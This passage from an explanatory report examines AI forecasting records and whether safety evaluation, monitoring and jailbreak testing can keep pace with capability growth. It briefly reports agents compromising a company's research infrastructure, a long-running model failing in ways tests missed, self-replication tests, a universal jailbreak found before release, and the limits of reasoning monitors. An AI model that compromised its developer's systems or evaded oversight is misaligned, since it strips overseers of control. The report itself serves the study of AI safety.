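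In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that tests judgment more directly. Researchers do something similar when they decide whether a line of reasoning is sound before any experiment can test it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but he said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

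The result shows that models lag behind people at this kind of judgment. Finding out whether they are catching up would take repeated measurements, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models' judgment may therefore have improved even without a clear trend, and newer models have done better than older ones on METR's evaluation-design task.

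### What the critics grant

Naam and Marcus both accept that AI is still improving. Naam calls the abilities shown in the companies' data impressive and says forecasters have often been stunningly accurate. Marcus describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a real advance and Mythos as "awfully good at coding". He attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, and expects the approach to work best in programming and mathematics, where formal checks are possible.

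AI can do long and difficult work when the problem has an exact statement and a computer can check the answer. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Without a complete check, errors get through more easily. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as The Rundown AI recounts. It revised another 14 on the same day.

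AI research combines both kinds of work. A researcher can measure whether a change makes training faster, but has to decide which of many possible changes deserves an expensive experiment. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at making that choice. In interviews, they credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

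## What expert panels and past forecasts show

The three views of the pace of progress rest on measurements: test scores, time horizons and companies' records of their own work. Another way to forecast is to ask people for a date or a probability. These judgmental forecasts can account for things that trend lines leave out, such as new laws or a change in how companies build AI. Enough of them can now be checked against what happened to show how forecasters tend to go wrong.

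### How judgmental forecasts are made

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the main expert surveys in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. In the most recent large survey, from 2023, AI researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Specialists know the technology, but none of them has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, though the data on this are limited.

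Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate in tournaments on world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that their accuracy persists for several years. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance. This large advantage concerns events less than a year away.

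The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people from industry.

Prediction platforms combine forecasts from anyone who wants to take part and reward accuracy with points or money. Their forecasts reflect news sooner than annual surveys do. On Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others.

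AI systems now compete on these platforms too. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI forecasters by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, well within the range of chance. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that July that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Metaculus result avoids this problem because people and AI answered the same questions in the same season.

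Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also have a product to sell, and they often phrase their forecasts in ways that are hard to score. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites a May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, no outcome would clearly prove the warning wrong.

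### How the milestone moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better could presumably do every job too. Some respondents may have allowed for the time employers would need to adopt such machines, but much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

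Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: an AI with a given ability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

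Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses LEAP's demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and over half of the panel must agree that it exists. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

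The experts' overall expectation is therefore later than 2050. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Several individuals expect AGI much sooner. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind co-founder's forecast. Demis Hassabis, also a DeepMind co-founder, gave the other DeepMind date in the table, which appeared in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimate in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, and Patel's own date comes from The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

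| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental work people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
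| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Anthropic staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. Legg's milestone requires only typical human ability, so Legg could be right about 2028 even if LEAP's experts are right about 2050. Patel's date is harder to reconcile with the LEAP experts' date. An AI as good as the best experts in every field would meet most of LEAP's definition, yet Patel expects it 20 years earlier.

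Anthropic's survey found that its staff and the US public had similar views of AI's current research ability but different expectations for 2027. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, as NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports. About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

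The two groups disagree mostly about how fast models will improve and less about what models can do now, so access to better models is probably not the main reason for the Anthropic staff's optimism. The staff have watched several generations of models arrive, which may have taught them something about the speed of improvement, but they also work for a company whose value depends on it.

### How forecasters did on benchmarks

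In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and about AI progress. By September 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

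| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. On the same survey, the participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not sceptical of new technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

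People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, a total of 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Half of the forecasters expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The last column is the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected.

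| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

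The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of participants answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the actual gain over o3's score of 71.7% was only 56% of the gain forecasters expected. Overall, though, the forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two.

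LEAP's panellists have been too cautious so far. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the score meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. So the jump was smaller than the percentages make it look.

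In its 2026 survey, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters, who had been the more cautious group in 2022, expected this in 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above Mythos's level, which would take about six months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

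### How AI 2027 was graded

The *AI 2027* scenario made enough numerical predictions for its creators to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario, so 100% means the same pace and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario came out in April 2025 and predicted that the leading AI company would reach a value of $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value around October, about six months after publication instead of two, which is a pace of roughly a third.

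Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such figures by category and found in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had been especially slow, with a best score of 74.5% by mid-2025 against a prediction of 85%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against a prediction of $18 billion.

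The grade depends a good deal on the graders' choices. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained an error. Their score for AI's effect on research speed was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

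A preliminary analysis in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the improvement may come from leaving the mid-2025 benchmark predictions out of the August version, since those included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. They also recorded a qualitative miss, the scenario's prediction that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. There is little sign that it has.

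Even the lowest of these grades implies rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. If the steady trends described earlier continue, it would arrive in December 2028 or later. The grades therefore give some support to the accelerating view, but only if the scenario is also right that progress will speed up in 2027, which grading its predictions for 2025 could not test.

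### Cotra's forecast and correction

On 14 January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Within weeks, her median looked too low.

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, partly because of how Claude Opus 4.6 did on individual tasks. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably.

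Her forecast for general capability has held up much better. She predicted that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September, and growth of 14 points a year would take the record to about 170 by the end of December. Her two forecasts were not very consistent with each other. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, a 15-point gain would mean three doublings, from 4 hours and 49 minutes to about 39 hours. The slower trend in horizons since 2019 had lowered her horizon estimate.

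Nobody can yet say whether Cotra's upward correction went too far, because time horizons this long are hard to measure. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is above her original median but far below her revised one.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Broad panels have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, and they have also underestimated some of its dangerous abilities. In a study of biological risks, most experts thought AI would not cross one important threshold until 2030, but it crossed it in early 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to high that year, and OpenAI did. Underestimates of dangerous abilities matter most for safety because they leave developers less time to prepare than they planned.

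These examples probably exaggerate the tendency, because a forecast that puts a breakthrough too late is proved wrong as soon as the breakthrough happens, while one that puts it too early can't be counted as wrong until the predicted date has passed. In LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30% or less. These are famous open problems in mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled one of them 14 years before the deadline. Equally confident forecasts of AGI by 2028 or 2030 can't be proved wrong until those years have passed.

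Questions with a fixed date are a fairer test, and the results are mixed. The 2022 panel's forecasts for 2025 were far too low, the AI Digest group's were about right, and those in *AI 2027* were too high. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were also mostly too high. Forecasters who expected rapid change were more accurate on benchmarks than those who did not, though some overshot.

It is less clear that people expect economic effects too soon. The largest error in the 2025 survey was an underestimate. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. Outdated starting figures explain part of the miss, but revenue still grew about 4.8-fold in the year, when many participants had assumed it would double or triple.

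Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much it changes the wider economy. The little evidence available on wider effects suggests that some forecasts were too high. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic halved its own estimate of AI's effect on productivity in January 2026 after accounting for how often Claude fails. Participants in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

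The boldest economic forecasts cannot be checked until 2030. Answers from Anthropic's staff imply US economic growth of 17.1% in that year, while answers from the public imply 5.4%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The economy grew 2.2% in 2025. Most of the staff also expect unemployment above 12% by 2030, compared with 4.2% in October 2026.

### Short-range skill and long-range forecasts

Forecasters' short-range records have so far not settled the long-range question. In the 2022 study, participants' accuracy on the scored questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well.

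People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. In an example from Epoch AI, Eli Lifland thinks high scores on research benchmarks would mean that full automation is close, while Ege Erdil thinks they are weaker evidence of it. Even a perfect forecast of every score in 2027 would not settle their disagreement.

Long-range forecasts also include low probabilities that a single outcome cannot test. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. If that does not happen, the 10% estimate may still have been right. Checking it would take many similar forecasts, but this kind of transformation happens at most once.

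Better forecasting tools may not help much with safety decisions. AI forecasters do well on questions such as who will win an election, but safety decisions usually depend on conditional questions, such as how much a pause at one company would delay a dangerous ability. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it around late 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts expect gradual improvement.

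### What could tell the three views apart by the end of 2027

The three views lead to different predictions for the next year, some of which are easy to check. The table extends earlier figures using two assumptions. For the accelerating view, the growth of the best ECI score doubles to 28 points a year from the start of 2027. For the view that benchmarks overstate progress, reliability on OpenAI's own research tasks keeps improving as slowly as it seems to have between March and October 2026.

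| At the end of 2027 | Progress accelerates | Progress stays steady | Benchmarks overstate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | about 198 | about 184 | about 184 |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | more than 2½ hours | about 2½ hours | about 27 minutes |
| Automated Coder | probably exists | does not exist yet | does not exist yet |

The ECI score can distinguish the accelerating view from the other two only if the gain appears in the best score across all companies, because a gain at one company could mean that it was catching up. The success rate on real tasks distinguishes the critics' view from everyone else's, but the comparison is fair only if OpenAI keeps the mix of tasks constant.

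The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, expects an autonomous AI team to beat human-led research on AI models in a direct contest by 2027, given equal time and computing power, with the AI setting its own agenda. Only two of the review's ten predictions from 2025 fully came true, which suggests some caution. Sarma and colleagues argue that if AI automates more than half of AI research, planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of research tasks at Anthropic from start to finish, under human supervision.

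A deliberate slowdown would make all these results harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, but OpenAI has already paused some training for safety reasons. If no Automated Coder exists at the end of 2027, forecasters will have to work out whether AI progressed more slowly than they expected or companies chose to slow it down.

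## The case that evaluation can keep pace by changing its methods

If evaluation is falling behind, developers could slow down, or evaluators could change how they work. Evaluators could forecast dangerous abilities, hand much of the testing and safety research to AI, and monitor models continuously instead of testing them once before release. Supporters argue that safety work has to be finished before a model crosses a threshold, so it can advance more slowly than capability if it starts early enough.

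### Setting a warning level

A developer can set a warning level by working backwards from the threshold. If L is the time the safeguards take to build and D is the doubling time of the ability, then:

warning level = threshold ÷ 2^(L ÷ D)

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. The safeguards take eight months to build, and horizons double every four months. The developer must start work when its models reach 10 hours, because the horizon will double twice during the project. If it waits until they reach 20 hours, a model will cross the threshold four months before the safeguards are ready.

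A developer that tests every two months may notice up to two months late that a model has passed the warning level. It should therefore allow ten months of lead time instead of eight, which lowers the warning level to about 7 hours.

Better scaffolding can also raise a model's ability after it has been tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in late 2024 agents with the best outside scaffolding had an average success rate almost 40% higher than minimally equipped models on the software benchmark SWE-bench. A new model with basic tools typically did worse than the previous generation's best agent, although the gap has since shown signs of closing.

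A margin based on past growth is too small if growth speeds up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. At the threefold rate, a horizon roughly doubles in eight months, so a developer relying on that rate would have set the warning at 19 hours. At the tenfold rate, models go from 19 hours to 40 in less than four months, so the safeguards arrive about four months late.

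Measurement error can be larger than the whole margin. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, would include both a model at half the warning level and one well past the threshold. METR's central estimate of 12 hours was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, a model that Lee notes came out two months earlier. If that jump was real, a single release covered one of the two doublings in a fourfold margin.

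A developer can allow for such errors by lowering the warning level at which it starts building safeguards. For the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the level would drop from 10 hours to a little over 4. The developer may then build safeguards about five months before it needs them, but that will usually cost much less than halting a training run.

### Testing the parts of a dangerous ability

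Testing only whether models can complete a dangerous task often gives poor warning, because their success rate can stay low and then rise quickly. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, an increase from 70% to 90% in its success rate on each step raises its overall success rate from 3% to 35%. Scoring each step lets testers follow the improvement throughout, instead of seeing almost nothing at first and then a sudden jump.

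AISI tests precursors, the skills a model would need for a dangerous ability, along with simplified versions of the ability itself. In its self-replication tests, which check whether a model could spread copies of itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously. Its cybersecurity tasks have four levels of difficulty, so progress on the easier levels gives early warning of progress on the harder ones. Models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and half the time by late 2025. The first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires ten years of human experience, also appeared in 2025.

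AISI estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose safeguard project takes eight months would set the warning at half the threshold instead of a quarter. But AISI calls eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so the developer should start the project no later than when models reach half the threshold.

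### How accurate the forecasts have been

Researchers have tested two kinds of forecast that a warning system could use. One predicts how well future models will do on a benchmark. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by backtesting them on data from 38 models, using older results to predict newer ones that were already known.

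The method they chose first uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on people's choices between the answers of competing models, and then uses the rating to predict the benchmark score. In February 2025, they forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified and agents with little elicitation would reach 54%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high, almost the same error as in the AI Digest survey.

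An error in this direction is less harmful for safety because it leads the developer to prepare too early. It was also surprising, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative. But one benchmark is limited evidence, and skill at fixing software is only loosely related to most dangerous abilities.

The other sort of forecast concerns rare failures. A developer might test a few thousand requests before release, after which the model answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a given harmful behaviour. The highest probability in the sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so the researchers extended the trend to larger numbers of requests. Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 1,000 requests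 to a million.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports much larger errors. It tested forecasts of the risk that a response would begin with a blocklisted word or word fragment, using 11 open models and 85,601 prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. In the Gemma 3 family, that ratio was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

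Each of these forecasts used only 44 prompts, and the factors are worst cases, so a developer with a large test set should do better. But the errors understated the risk, and a developer could not have known in advance which model would have the largest error. The paper proposes training models so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a real case of short warning. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's progress, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity within its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic believed it had not reached that point. thezvi recounts that the Opus 5.5 documentation then put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. About six weeks later, METR published its estimate of about 2x, and Ajeya Cotra concluded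 from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Some of the increase from 1.5 to 2 probably reflects newer models and better data rather than a change in those six weeks. But a company that began an eight-month project when its estimate reached 1.5 would still have had most of the work to do when it reached 2. A useful warning would have had to come at a much smaller speed-up, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

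### Using AI to build and run evaluations

AI can shorten the work that follows a warning. Evaluators already use it to grade answers and read records when people would take too long to do so. AISI uses language models to score laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and it checked the scoring by having people carry out some of the procedures in the lab. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as a possible way to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR was looking for alternatives to timing developers because many of them now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

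Designing a good evaluation is harder. Models designed evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, and METR's researchers thought none of them were useful, Newsroom America reports. But the newest models moved from clearly below METR's bar to around it. A modest further improvement could make their designs useful, so the November result is weak evidence about what models will do in 2027.

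The task is both valuable and difficult because a useful evaluation has to reveal something that existing tests miss. No program can check whether it does, so reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

In OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, agents were similarly far more successful at monitoring and analysis than at building environments to train and test models. AI can therefore take over much of the work of running and analysing tests before it can take over building them. Suppose design and construction take 40% of an evaluation project's time, and running the tests and analysing the results take the other 60%. If AI cuts the time for running and analysis to a fifth, the whole project takes 52% as long as before. Any further gain has to come mainly from faster design and construction.

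TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test some experimental tools in a day instead of several, but that seemingly finished work can still contain mistakes. In an evaluation, such mistakes can give false reassurance. If an agent builds a test with a broken tool, every model will fail and will seem to lack the ability being tested. People need to confirm that each test can be passed, for instance by solving it themselves, and this takes longer as the tasks get longer.

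### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research

Some hope that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research. If so, faster progress needn't shrink the time available, because the margin depends on the ratio of the safeguard project's length to the doubling time. The table uses the earlier example of a 40-hour threshold, a four-month doubling time and an eight-month project.

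| Effect of AI on research | Doubling time | Safeguard project | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further speed-up | 4 months | 8 months | 10 hours |
| Capability and safety work both twice as fast | 2 months | 4 months | 10 hours |
| Capability twice as fast, safety work 1.3 times | 2 months | 6.2 months | 4.7 hours |
| Capability twice as fast, safety work unchanged | 2 months | 8 months | 2.5 hours |

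If both kinds of work speed up equally, the developer can keep the same warning level. If only capability research speeds up, the developer has to start when its models are at a sixteenth of the threshold, by which time it may be too late.

Some safety work should speed up at least as much as capability research. A program can check whether an attack got past a classifier, how many harmless requests the classifier blocked by mistake, or whether a security patch closed a hole. Once AI does much of the research, a company can also shift research effort to safety by reassigning computing power, which is easier than persuading people to change fields.

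OpenAI showed in August 2026 how quickly such a shift can happen. When it restricted work on Astra, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by about 59% within a week, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Allocation to other classes of model rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. The case therefore shows that a company can redirect its resources quickly, but not that it will redirect them to safety.

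The work that matters most for highly capable models is probably the hardest to speed up. Researchers who want to know whether a model would deceive them when it could get away with it have no known correct answers to check their results against. A team drops a capability method when it lowers a score, but a failed safety method may look successful until the model does something harmful. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Fable 5 did only somewhat better than guessing on the TASTE benchmark, which consists of AI safety proposals.

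These results suggest that AI will speed up work on safeguards against misuse more than research on models' own inclinations. If so, a developer would need a wider margin for thresholds about a model acting against its instructions than for thresholds about people misusing it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company would keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, but that "broader interventions are required". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. His doubt that technical work will be enough carries extra weight because he leads research at a company that stands to gain from the more hopeful view.

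### More people and continuous monitoring

A simpler way to catch up is to put more resources into safety. From January to September 2026, the working time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and the absolute increase was larger than in any other major research area at the company. OpenAI hired people and moved existing researchers into safety work, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident in July.

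At that pace, recorded safety work doubles in just under ten months. Time horizons double more than twice as fast, but safety work doesn't have to match them, since a safeguard that works can protect against many abilities. The human hours may also understate the growth in safety work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6), though the question was hypothetical and covered all research, not just safety.

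The amount of AI activity that needs watching has grown faster than the safety teams. In June 2026, agents at OpenAI did less work than people. By the company's September report, they were doing 3.1 days of work for every eight hours of human labour, more than triple the June ratio. People can read only a small part of this work, so most monitoring has to be automatic.

Continuous monitoring can find problems that pre-deployment tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and improved the model's training. It also gave users more control and added trajectory-level monitoring, which examines a whole sequence of actions rather than each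 one separately. Then it restored limited access.

Long tasks make this kind of monitoring more important because the model has more chances to do something unwanted. If the chance is 0.1% at each step, a 20-step test will reveal a problem about 2% of the time, but a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance of including at least one. A developer could run longer tests but would have to guess which situations matter, whereas those situations arise on their own in ordinary use.

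Outside evaluators are moving in the same direction. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan for periodic assessments of the risk from each AI company, instead of focusing on one model at a time. They would combine capability tests with real-world effects, extrapolation and information from the companies. METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic went deeper but took four researchers 11 weeks. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 55% in that time. A continuous presence would avoid some of that delay, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

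Monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun, which is a serious limitation. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, the company shut down the service it used to run training environments because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI could stop the agents and tighten its security. Learning from failures in this way is acceptable while they are small enough to recover from, but it is a poor approach to abilities that could cause irreversible harm the first time they are used. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would also become less useful if models wrote down less of their reasoning.

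The July cases also complicate the claim that evaluation can keep pace without slowing development. OpenAI's monitoring worked because the company was willing to stop what it was monitoring. Its pauses were short and limited to certain models and kinds of training, and most of the computing power freed from Astra went to other models, so the pauses may have slowed overall development only slightly. A developer that refused even such pauses would get much less protection from the same monitoring.

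### Safeguards that take more effort to break

The best evidence that safeguards can improve quickly comes from jailbreaking tests. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain kinds of malicious request. If that were a steady trend, the effort required would double about every five weeks, much faster than time horizons do.

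The comparison covers only two models, however, and AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies between models. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Making attacks more laborious still helps, because many people who could manage an attack that takes minutes could not manage one that takes an expert days. This protects less against a well-funded group, or once someone publishes a working method.

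The testing of GPT-5.5 in 2026 shows how uneven the progress has been. Before OpenAI released the model, AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cybersecurity jailbreaks they had verified. The testing exposed a weakness while OpenAI could still correct it. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the correction worked.

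## The case that evaluation cannot keep pace unless development slows

Better methods make safety work faster, but some of it still takes months, and many people inside the AI companies think development may have to slow down to allow time for it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, as thezvi recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that capability might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown in September.

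### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

- The abilities of frontier models grow exponentially or faster.
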